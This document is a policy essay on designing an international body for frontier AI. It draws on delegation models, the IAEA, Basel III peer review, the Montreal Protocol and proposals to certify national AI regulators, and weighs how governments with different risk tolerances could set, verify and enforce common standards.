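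Suppose two of the invented governments, B and D, must each decide how long a developer has to wait for tests before releasing a model. B would ideally require 90 days and D 30 (all figures here are invented). Each dislikes moving away from its ideal and dislikes a gap between the two waiting periods. The loss from each rises with the square of the difference, scaled so that 30 days counts as 100 points, and a government's total loss is the average of the two.

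If they decide separately, each government's best choice is halfway between its own ideal and the other's policy. D chooses 50 days and B chooses 70. Each is then 20 days from its ideal and 20 days from the other, and loses about 44 points. A shared body minimising their combined loss would choose 54 days for D and 66 for B. Each government would then be 24 days from its ideal but only 12 days from the other, and would lose 40 points. The body does better because a government deciding alone ignores how much the other gains when it moves closer.

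This assumes that everyone knows the ideals. If they don't, D has a reason to claim that it wants 20 days, because B might then shorten its own period. B knows this, so to be believed D has to spend more than a government with a less extreme ideal would be willing to spend to copy it. In the model, each government spends just enough to prove its true ideal, so nobody is deceived, but the governments don't get the money back.

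Governments have more reason to exaggerate when a shared body decides. If D could convince everyone that its ideal period was 10 days shorter than it is, B acting alone would cut its own period by about 3 days, while the body would cut B's by 4 days and D's by 6. With these numbers, governments spend 1.8 times as much on signals when the body decides.

The table applies the formulas in Awad and Riquelme's *Supplementary Information for “International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation”* to the example. It shows each government's average loss in points, with the part due to signalling in brackets. In the last column, the governments write a single waiting period of 60 days into the treaty, so there is no later decision to influence. The calculations for all three arrangements assume that both governments obey.

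| How closely each knows the other's ideal (invented example) | Decide separately | Body sets both periods | Treaty fixes 60 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 3 days | 46.7 (2.2) | 44.0 (3.9) | 50.2 (0) |
| Within 15 days | 56.5 (10.2) | 60.0 (18.3) | 54.2 (0) |

Governments do best to let the body decide if they know each other well. Otherwise, they lose more from signalling than they gain from coordination, and a fixed number is better than either letting the body decide or deciding separately. Deciding separately becomes better than using the body once the uncertainty exceeds about 8 days in either direction. Even if the governments cared about almost nothing except coordination, that cutoff would rise only to about 11 days.

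### What the model means by alignment

In their 2022 draft, Awad and Riquelme found that governments gain more from delegation when their expected ideals are further apart, because governments that nearly agree already coordinate without help. If the expected ideals of B and D were 90 days apart instead of 60, the cutoff would rise from 8 days of uncertainty to 12. This finding is consistent with the condition that governments be "sufficiently aligned" if "aligned" means that both governments value coordination highly, which is how the draft uses the word in one passage.

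Greater disagreement makes the body's decisions harder to enforce. If the body told B to require 66 days while D required 54, B would prefer 72 and would obey only if the penalty for disobeying were at least 4 points. With ideals 90 days apart, the penalty would have to be at least 9 points.

According to the model, governments with different risk tolerances can gain from delegating to a shared body if they know how their tolerances differ and can ensure that the body's decisions are followed. Governments dealing with frontier AI do poorly on the first condition, since no major one has stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. They could publish their tolerances, or write more of the rules themselves and leave the body less to decide.

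A large country may not gain from delegating authority. In one case in the model's appendix, one state cares only about its own conditions. That state always loses from delegation to a body that weighs both states' interests equally, and the other always gains. The second state could pay the first to join, or give it more say over decisions. In the 2022 draft, Awad and Riquelme name China and the United States as examples of large countries that care relatively little about coordination.

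The model probably overstates how much governments would spend on signalling, because Awad and Riquelme chose an equilibrium in which governments reveal their preferences completely, which they describe as the worst case for such spending. They also left out expertise, a major reason to create an AI evaluator. The model therefore applies best to a body that chooses limits or waiting periods, and is of little use for one that only measures what AI models can do.

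### Divided governments and an existing body

Once a body exists, differences among governments also increase the risk that policy will drift away from what they wanted, as Nanou (2026) notes in the conference paper *Delegation Under Contestation*. The body's staff can act more freely because the governments can't agree on how to correct them.

Suppose the staff choose the common risk limit for the five invented governments, and four of the five must agree to replace it. As before, each government prefers a limit closer to its own. The staff can then choose anything from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, a tenfold range, without being overruled. If they choose 0.3 percent, A, B and C want something stricter but can't find a fourth vote. If the governments' own limits were closer together, at 0.08, 0.09, 0.1, 0.11 and 0.12 percent, the staff could choose only between 0.09 and 0.11 percent.

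The members can close this gap by letting a simple majority overrule the staff. Only 0.1 percent, C's limit, would then be safe from being overruled. But a simple majority gives a cautious minority less protection, so A might prefer to accept the risk of leaving the decision to the staff.

Nanou also asks whether working through an international body can bring governments' preferences closer together. If it can, a body that suits its members badly at first might suit them better later. Her abstract reports no results, and it would be unwise to design an AI body assuming that the United States and its partners will come to agree.

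### What 72 organisations show

Hooghe and Marks studied the formal rules of 72 international organisations, as they stood in 2010, to look for patterns in how much authority governments hand over. Nearly all of the organisations had at least 50 permanent staff, a written constitution and a decision-making body that met every year.

They measured delegation by asking whether the secretariat could take the initiative in nine areas, such as proposing policy, drafting the budget or suspending a member. For pooling, they looked at six kinds of decision and asked whether members could decide without unanimity, whether the result bound them, and whether each government had to ratify it. The two scores were almost unrelated. The Andean Community, for example, has a powerful secretariat, but its governments keep their vetoes, while the International Maritime Organization has a weak secretariat and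 makes extensive use of majority voting.

| Feature of the organisation | Delegation | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Covers more policy areas | More | Less |
| Has more members | More | More |
| One member is far more powerful than the rest | Less | No clear effect |
| Members are more democratic | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Hooghe and Marks estimate that the secretariat typically has the initiative in one or two of the nine areas when an organisation has a single task, and in four or five when it covers 20 policies. They think a broad agenda makes coordination harder, so members need an independent secretariat. It also makes each government more afraid of losing a vote on something its voters care about, so members keep their vetoes. Organisations with many members give up vetoes because requiring unanimity would stop them from deciding anything.

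An AI body with one task and worldwide membership would probably make many of its decisions by majority vote, which is known as pooling. It is harder to predict how much authority its members would delegate to its staff, because bodies with narrow tasks tend to delegate less and bodies with many members tend to delegate more. Delegation also tends to be lower when one member is very powerful. These features explain about two thirds of the variation in pooling but only about a quarter of the variation in delegation.

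The study can't settle whether governments with different preferences delegate less. Hooghe and Marks found no effect when they added a measure of such differences, but the only suitable data were countries' votes at the United Nations. Two governments can vote alike there and have very different tolerances for AI risk. Hooghe and Marks say a valid test needs better data. Another limitation is that their delegation score measures influence over an organisation's agenda but leaves out powers such as inspecting a laboratory, so an AI inspectorate with great practical power could score close to zero.

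### Officials who design the next body

Officials from existing international organisations often help governments design new ones, and they may benefit from the result. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) found that such officials had taken part in designing 65 percent of a random sample of international bodies. That figure includes cases in which they did little more than provide secretarial services, so it overstates how often they had real influence.

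In some cases, international officials have had a great deal of influence over the design of new bodies. By the early 1990s, six international organisations were running separate AIDS programmes and competing for money. In 1993 the donor governments demanded a single new body. All six organisations opposed the idea, but the donors still asked the organisations' officials to design the new body, UNAIDS. The officials gave their own organisations permanent seats on its board. They also reserved five seats for civil society groups, contrary to usual United Nations practice.

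Johnson and Urpelainen explain this by governments' need for expertise. Officials who know how to build an organisation can do the minimum if they have nothing to gain, so governments offer them influence over its design, even when the two sides disagree. The data fit this explanation, since officials had more freedom where governments needed more expertise, and governments working alone mostly created forums for discussion.

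After the oil shock of 1973, some members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used its unanimity rule to block a joint energy policy. The others, led by the United States, set up the International Energy Agency. OECD officials took part in the negotiations and won their secretary-general the right to nominate the new agency's head. Cautious governments could likewise leave a blocked forum and start their own AI body, but Johnson and Urpelainen's theory assumes that opponents can't stop them. The United States and China could stop them just by withholding access to their developers.

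Much of the expertise on frontier AI is in national testing institutes and AI companies. Governments that need that expertise may have to give both some influence over how the tests work. They should therefore agree among themselves on the board seats, the budget and the appointment rules before asking anyone else for technical help.

### The three powers proposed in September 2026

The Norwegian and Finnish call of September asked governments to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The wording does not specify how much authority the institution would have, and governments with different risk tolerances would worry about different versions of that authority.

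The first power is to set standards. A strict government would fear that a weak compromise would become the most anyone can ask for, because developers would cite it as proof that their models are safe. A lax government would fear that a voluntary standard would later gain legal force, as Codex standards did. A treaty could address both fears by making the standard a minimum and stating that other agreements can't give it more legal force without a new vote. If its members can't agree on how much risk to accept, they could still let the staff set testing methods while keeping the power to set risk limits.

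Verification is harder to agree on. "Enabling" it could mean sending inspectors into a developer's offices, or only writing methods for national institutes to apply. A strict government would fear that, if national institutes do the testing, the home jurisdiction will test its own developers and everyone else will have to trust the result. It would also fear inspectors who see only what the developer chooses to show them, because a clean report from them would be worse than none. A lax government that hosts a developer would worry that an inspector, possibly from a rival country, could leak trade secrets, details of unfixed vulnerabilities or, in the worst case, the model's weights.

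Governments could reduce the second fear by having inspectors run tests on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. They could also let the host reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA's agreements do. In September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, so a strict government should ask for a limit on how many a host may reject.

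Even the power to convene states, which looks the mildest of the three, requires someone to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. If the members decide, a strict government would expect the developer's home jurisdiction to dispute the evidence until the model is on sale. If the staff decide, a lax government would fear that a premature alarm would scare customers and lead to demands for a halt, which the meeting could not order.

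At WHO, one official, the director-general, can declare an international health emergency after hearing a committee of experts. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus and advised waiting, and the director-general declared the emergency a week later. An AI body could instead require its members to meet within a few days whenever an agreed test gives an agreed result. That would leave the staff little discretion over the most contested step, and the members would still decide what to do.

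### The comparison with the IAEA

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. But the IAEA's standards have very different legal force from its inspections.

The agency's safety standards cover subjects such as reactor design and radiation doses. They bind the agency in its own work, and they bind governments in projects the agency assists. In other projects, a government may adopt, change or ignore them, unless it has promised elsewhere to follow them. The agency sends experts to review a power station's safety only when the government invites them.

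Safeguards inspections are based on treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA. Under these agreements, the agency's inspectors check records, measure nuclear material and install cameras and seals. If the agency's board finds that a government has broken its agreement, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council.

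IAEA inspectors don't check whether reactors meet the agency's safety standards. An AI institution that verified compliance with its own safety standards would have a power that the IAEA lacks. If governments copied the IAEA exactly, their AI safety standards would be advice, and the inspectors would check something else, such as whether a company had trained a model in secret.

Nuclear inspectors can also weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The nearest equivalent measure for AI is computing power, which is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

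The treaty also exempts the countries with the most dangerous technology from compulsory inspections. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept some inspections voluntarily. The other members accepted compulsory inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. An AI institution that divided duties as the IAEA does could have strong powers over countries with no frontier developers and very weak powers over the United States and China.

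Governments delegated authority to the IAEA in steps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each government decides whether to sign it, and more than 130 have brought it into force. An AI body could start the same way, with shared tests for every member and a separate agreement for those willing to accept inspections. A strict government would gain little from the inspection agreement unless the countries with frontier developers signed it too.

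## Keeping governments to the standard and judging whether it works

A government that joins an agreement in good faith may still want to break it later, for instance when its leading developer is about to lose customers to a foreign rival. Let *G* be what the government would gain by breaking the rule, *q* the chance that other members find out, *r* the chance that they respond if they find out, and *L* what the government would lose from their response. If the government considers only these factors, it will comply as long as *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *G*.

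Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking a rule and lose 60 if the other members responded (the figures are invented). If members detect half of all breaches and respond to half of those, the government would lose 15 on average by breaking the rule, so it complies. If they respond to only a quarter of the breaches they detect, the average loss falls to 7.5 and the government gains by breaking the rule. Even excellent inspections can therefore fail to deter anyone, because the other members find it awkward to act on what the inspectors report.

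### From publication to loss of market access

The mildest way to hold governments to a standard is to publish their results. This works when the figures are comparable and people at home care about them. In December 2001 the OECD published the first results of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. It had no power over Germany or the United States. German pupils scored below average, which shocked voters, and within a few years the state governments had adopted common standards for schools. American pupils scored about average, and American politicians took little notice.

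Public rankings fail to hold governments to a standard when nobody in the country cares about the results, or when governments put pressure on the publisher. The World Bank stopped ranking countries' business regulations in 2021 after investigators found that staff had improperly altered China's figures under pressure from senior managers.

In a peer review, officials from other member governments examine a country's rules and grade them. These officials know what to look for, so a minister can't easily dismiss their judgment. But they may be lenient with a country whose officials will soon review their own country's rules, and a government that is willing to accept a bad grade may ignore it.

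Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's tests or approvals, gives members something to lose. The United States and the EU agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator first assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, finishing in July 2019. A country whose inspectors became careless could lose this recognition, and its manufacturers would again face two sets of inspections.

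Companies may seek out the most lenient regulator. A car that one EU country approves can be sold in all of them, and carmakers could choose which national authority to ask. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions properly only during tests. European authorities had approved the cars. The EU later gave the European Commission power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers.

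Differences in risk tolerance make this worse. If the five invented governments recognised each other's approvals, a developer would apply to E, which accepts a yearly risk of 1 percent, and could then sell in A, which accepts 0.01 percent. The governments could avoid this by recognising only each other's test results and keeping their own limits.

The strongest of these tools is loss of market access. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's supervision of its airlines fell short of ICAO's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. Mexico changed its law and hired inspectors to get the restriction lifted. This tool works only when the other country can't do without the market, and when members accept that their own consumers and companies will lose a supplier. No foreign regulator could realistically restrict American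 airlines in the same way.

### How the Basel ratio works

The Basel Committee relies on peer review because its decisions have no legal force. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and each promises to write the committee's standards into its own rules.

The main standard is a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage weight that reflects its risk. The bank below is invented, but the weights come from the Basel standard.

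| Asset | Amount, $ billion | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bonds of its own government | 30 | 0 percent | 0 |
| Home loans at 60 to 80 percent of the home's value | 100 | 30 percent | 30 |
| Loans to companies without a credit rating | 70 | 100 percent | 70 |
| Total | 200 | | 100 |

If shareholders have put in $8 billion, the ratio is 8 / 100, or 8 percent. The Basel minimum for this kind of capital is 4.5 percent, and a bank must limit its dividends unless it holds another 2.5 percent as a buffer. This bank is above the combined 7 percent by $1 billion. (A real calculation also adds amounts for trading losses and for failures such as fraud.)

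The ratio is misleading if the weights don't match the real risks. European banks could give Greek government bonds a weight of zero up to 2012, when private lenders lost more than half of the bonds' face value. Large banks may also use their own models to estimate risk. If this bank's model gave home loans a weight of 15 percent and company loans 50 percent, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $50 billion and its ratio would double to 16 percent, with no change in what it owned or owed.

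In 2013 the committee published a test in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, differences between models could move that ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction. The final Basel III package, which the committee agreed on in December 2017, limits the problem by requiring risk-weighted assets under a bank's own model to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. The invented bank would have to use $72.5 billion in risk-weighted assets, for a capital ratio of about 11 percent.

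### How members grade one another

Since 2012, teams of officials from other members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, chapter by chapter. They assess how much each difference affects actual banks, then publish a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Governments have often amended their rules during a review to get a better grade.

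In December 2014 the reviewers graded the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. The EU got its grade partly because it exempted banks' derivative contracts with many companies and governments from a capital charge. It publicly disputed the assessment and still has the exemption. The grade did it little harm, because its banks kept their access to New York and other financial centres.

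The reviewers also grade rules rather than the safety of banks. They found Switzerland compliant in 2013. At the end of 2022, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of 14.1 percent, far above the minimum. Three months later, the government had to arrange its rescue after customers withdrew their money.

### The final Basel III package in late 2026

American regulators first tried to exceed the standard. In 2023 they proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements significantly, but Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed them, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). The regulators published a milder version on 19 March 2026. Together with related changes, it would cut the capital that the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8 percent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies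 Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) gives 2.4 percent for the largest banks, perhaps because it counts fewer of the changes. Both figures are shares of existing capital, so a 4.8 percent cut would lower a 10 percent requirement to about 9.5 percent.

The American proposal set no date for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the Federal Reserve told a court the rules were still pending. On 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

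The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025. It twice postponed the rules on trading risk, now due in January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face them before American banks did. Britain also delayed. It plans to start applying the package in January 2027 and the rules on banks' own trading-risk models a year later. Wilkes (2026) reports in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* that British regulators were struggling to keep up with American changes to those rules. Experts told Wilkes that small differences in the American rules together gave banks a stronger incentive to use their own models.

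The Bank of England plans to cut capital requirements by 0.6 percentage points for the largest banks that lend mainly in Britain and by 0.3 points for major British banks as a whole, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*. Britain is free to make these cuts because they apply to requirements on top of the Basel minimum. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reported that the new Basel rules could cancel some of the relief for Barclays, while Lloyds expected to gain from both the new rules and the cuts.

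Peer review has kept three large jurisdictions working towards the Basel text for nine years, but each has delayed while watching the others. If the American rules take effect as proposed, reviewers may well find the United States closer to the text than before, even though its largest banks will hold less capital.

### How the ozone treaty bound unequal governments

The Montreal Protocol is legally binding, and its members initially disagreed about how strictly to control CFCs. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978 and wanted deep cuts in the chemicals. The European Community, whose companies were large exporters, preferred a limit on production. The 1987 compromise required wealthy countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

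Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, later called the treaty a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Governments began with limited cuts and went further as they gained confidence. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for wealthy countries forward to 1996.

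Assessment panels gave governments reasons to go further. At least every four years, separate panels report on the state of the ozone layer, on the effects of ultraviolet radiation, and on technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the affected industries, who know which substitutes work, though some of their employers sell those substitutes. The panels advise governments, which vote on the schedules.

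Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries got later deadlines and, from 1990, money. According to Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*, wealthy countries must stop using HCFCs, a group of milder ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra costs of switching, and donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to set up the fund.

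The treaty also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and restricts trade in some products that contain them. This gave manufacturing countries a reason to join, and it appears to have persuaded South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992. A non-member can avoid the trade restrictions by showing that it meets the treaty's limits.

Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without every government's consent. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. If all 198 members voted, 132 would have to agree. The change binds all members after six months, including those who voted against it. Members have never needed such a vote, but the possibility of one may have made reluctant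 governments more willing to compromise.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which replaced the older chemicals and are powerful greenhouse gases. According to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc*, 174 of the 198 members have ratified it.

An AI agreement could divide decisions the same way. A qualified majority could tighten an existing cyberattack test, for instance by raising its token limit, while adding a threshold for a new danger would require ratification. But if the voting rule also required a majority of the countries that host the leading developers, and only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto.

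### What the ozone treaty achieved

Governments have ended 99.5 percent of the use of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). If they keep the present controls, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, Perfil reports. Many of the banned chemicals also warm the planet, and The New Indian Express cites an estimate that the controls will prevent about 2.5°C of warming by 2100.

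Members of the Montreal Protocol have dealt with breaches mostly by negotiating. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop using CFCs by 1996. Members restricted its exports of the chemicals, donors helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Powerful members could also obtain exemptions. When wealthy countries were due to give up the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, the United States won permission to keep using more than a third of the amount it had used earlier, largely for its farmers.

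The treaty's greatest advantage is that scientists can check governments' reports by measuring the air. Governments had reported almost no production of the chemical CFC-11 since 2010, but in 2018 American researchers showed that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen most of the way back. KT Press reports that a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of the gas HFC-23 is still unexplained. Secretly training a dangerous AI model leaves no such trace, so an international AI body would depend much more on inspectors, records of computing power and employees who report breaches.

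The treaty still has weaknesses. Campaigners at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026 called for stronger action against illegal trade and more monitoring stations, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments at the same meeting agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. That is 28 percent less than for the previous three years, and little more than half the lowest estimate of need from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Poorer countries accepted the commitments partly because of the money, so a shrinking fund could weaken compliance later.

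### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these tools. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify governments whose laws and regulators meet them. It would not certify companies or models. National regulators would inspect developers, and the organisation would check the regulators, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities.

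This division is meant to protect developers' secrets, because foreign officials would question the regulator instead of seeing how a company trains its models. Smaller countries without the staff for a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect their companies.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified government would have to license each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a regulator could stop a project even if the developer refused to comply.

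Trade restrictions would give the certificate its force. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and would refuse to sell them advanced chips and other inputs. Each government would normally prefer to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. But the organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, and a government that continued to trade with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate. In the terms used earlier, *r* rises because members no longer have to decide each time whether to respond.

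This also makes the system fragile. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could follow or drop the trade bans to keep doing business with it.

They think the bans would probably be lawful. WTO rules allow measures necessary to protect life and health, and make an exception for national security. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim and how much the ban contributes to it. As with food rules, they would also ask whether a milder measure was available, so a ban on every product that contains even a little foreign AI would be hard to defend.

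The evidence that similar systems work is mixed. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws on money laundering and lists the worst offenders. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This shows that the threat of listing can change laws, but they note that it is hard to tell whether criminals launder less money. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of that improvement came from better engines, radar and navigation, which airlines would have bought without ICAO.

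Certifying a regulator also doesn't remove the need to judge models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the British AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A regulator with good laws and honest staff could still approve a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues propose that national institutes audit developers' security and management as well as their models, and that the network of institutes have authority to pause development. This would be a much larger transfer of power than certification. They also found that proposed treaties set their thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so negotiators would have much to settle before certification could begin.

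Certification would cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect governments to resist controls on such systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments frequently regulate these uses through unpublished documents. A certified government could therefore keep its certificate after moving a company's riskiest project into a military programme.

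### If the largest AI powers refuse

The proposal's greatest difficulty is that the United States or China could refuse to take part. Certified countries could do without a small country's AI products, but if the United States refused, they would have to ban American models and the many products that use them. That would probably hurt their own economies before it hurt America's.

By the inequality at the start of this section, if a leading power thinks its advantage in AI is worth 100 and it would lose only 60 if excluded, it won't comply even if detection and response are certain. Members could increase that loss only by adding large markets to the group, and the largest would be outside the group.

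Export bans look more promising because a few countries make things that nobody else can. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American weapons, so the United States has leverage over both. The threat is also weak against China, because the United States and its allies already restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, which would lose little more by refusing certification.

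The United States could also retaliate against a ban on uncertified AI. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The ban would cost American companies far more than that tax.

Trager and colleagues answer part of this objection. They would reserve seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, to give them a say in the standards. They also accept that a group of like-minded countries could start without the others. But neither gives a leading power a strong reason to join if it thinks it can stay ahead without accepting anyone else's standards.

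The founders could borrow the ozone treaty's exception for non-members that meet its limits. An American developer that accepted an inspection and met the standard could sell in certified countries even if Washington refused certification. Some companies might agree, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call without their government. Members would not have to ban every American product, and the United States would have less reason to retaliate. But Washington would also feel less pressure to join, and it could forbid its companies to admit foreign inspectors. The exception would work best as a temporary measure while members try to persuade the American government to join.

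### Why high compliance can mislead

If every government that joins an agreement obeys it, the agreement may be working, or it may require only what they were already doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the second explanation is often correct.

Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that governments mostly keep their treaties even though nobody punishes breaches. In the Chayeses' view, most breaches result from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected changes, so members should respond with clarification, money and openness. Downs and colleagues agreed that governments mostly comply but rejected the Chayeses' conclusion. They compared judging treaties by compliance rates to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that stops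 rehearsing can keep its mistakes down by choosing easier music, and governments can keep their compliance high by choosing treaties that require little change.

They therefore measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. The more they agree to cut tariffs, the more each could gain by cheating, so deeper cuts need the threat of longer retaliation. A 5 percent cut holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about gains and losses, but stricter rules are likely to need longer retaliation wherever they make cheating more tempting.

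Some historical cases support them. When governments created the WTO in 1995, they agreed on deeper trade commitments than before and made punishment easier. Under the earlier system, the losing country could block a ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The naval treaty that followed the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922 required demanding cuts but included no way to enforce them, and several governments cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato*, for instance, weighed nearly twice what Japan had announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a lack of capacity.

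A standard with higher compliance can reduce risk less, as the example of the five invented governments shows. If all five adopt a floor of 1 percent, compliance is 100 percent, but nobody changes anything, so the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 1.65 percent. If they adopt a floor of 0.1 percent and E ignores it, compliance is only 80 percent, but the chance falls to 1.26 percent because D tightens its limit.

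Downs and colleagues also applied the argument to the Montreal Protocol. They cited economists who thought the treaty mostly wrote down cuts that companies were already prepared to make, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is a fair criticism of the first few years. American companies expected to sell substitutes, and the American government had estimated that the benefits to its own citizens would far exceed the costs.

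Downs and colleagues' verdict on the ozone treaty is much less convincing for what came later. Governments replaced a 50 percent cut with a complete ban and extended it to nearly a hundred chemicals. China and India had been using more CFCs and would probably have continued to do so for years without the fund and the trade limits. Scott Barrett, an economist whom Downs and colleagues cited, later credited the trade limits with much of the treaty's success. The treaty seems to have begun shallow and become deep as the money and pressure behind it increased. That fits the general argument of Downs and colleagues better than their verdict on this treaty.

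### Three tests of success

Nobody can observe what governments would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation on the day of signing and the trend before it as rough substitutes. Members of an AI body can record both before they start. The table adds two questions that matter when members differ in risk tolerance.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Sign of failure |
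|---|---|---|
| Did members do more than they would have done anyway? | Laws, budgets and developers' safeguards on the day of signing, the trend before it, and the changes since | Every member complies from the first day without changing anything |
| Did both the strictest and the laxest members stay? | Departures, exemptions and separate national rules | The strictest leaves because the floor is too low, or the laxest leaves or stays only by exemption |
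| Did a finding change a decision? | Releases delayed, safeguards added or rules amended after a test or review | Reports appear on time, but every release and every rule stays as planned |

A body has to pass all three tests, because each is easy to pass alone. Members with very different risk tolerances may stay together for decades if the rules are too vague to bother any of them. A developer may delay a model over a single test result if it already wanted to delay.

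The ozone treaty does well under these tests. Developing countries' use of the chemicals departed sharply from earlier trends, every country is a member, and the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions led to raids on factories. Its main weakness is the exemption for methyl bromide.

Basel's record is weaker. No member has left, and several amended their rules after reviews. But the EU kept its exemption, and all three large jurisdictions delayed the final package. It is also hard to say how much capital banks would hold without the committee, because regulators had their own reasons to demand more after the 2008 financial crisis.

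The network of AI testing institutes has changed how its members run tests, and members have found mistakes through their joint exercises. But no member has publicly attributed a decision to delay or restrict a model to one of those exercises. That doesn't make the network a failure, since it promised only better measurement, but governments shouldn't cite its smooth cooperation as evidence that they would keep to a common limit.

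Governments may also leave their decisions unchanged because developers, expecting a strict test, fixed their models before submitting them and the test found nothing. Evaluators could check for this by asking developers to keep dated records of the safeguards they added while preparing for the test. They could also ask each government to state in writing, before the first result arrives, what it would do if the model scored below, near or above the threshold. If a model then crosses the threshold and a government responds more mildly than it said it would, the other members will know that the finding failed to change its decision.
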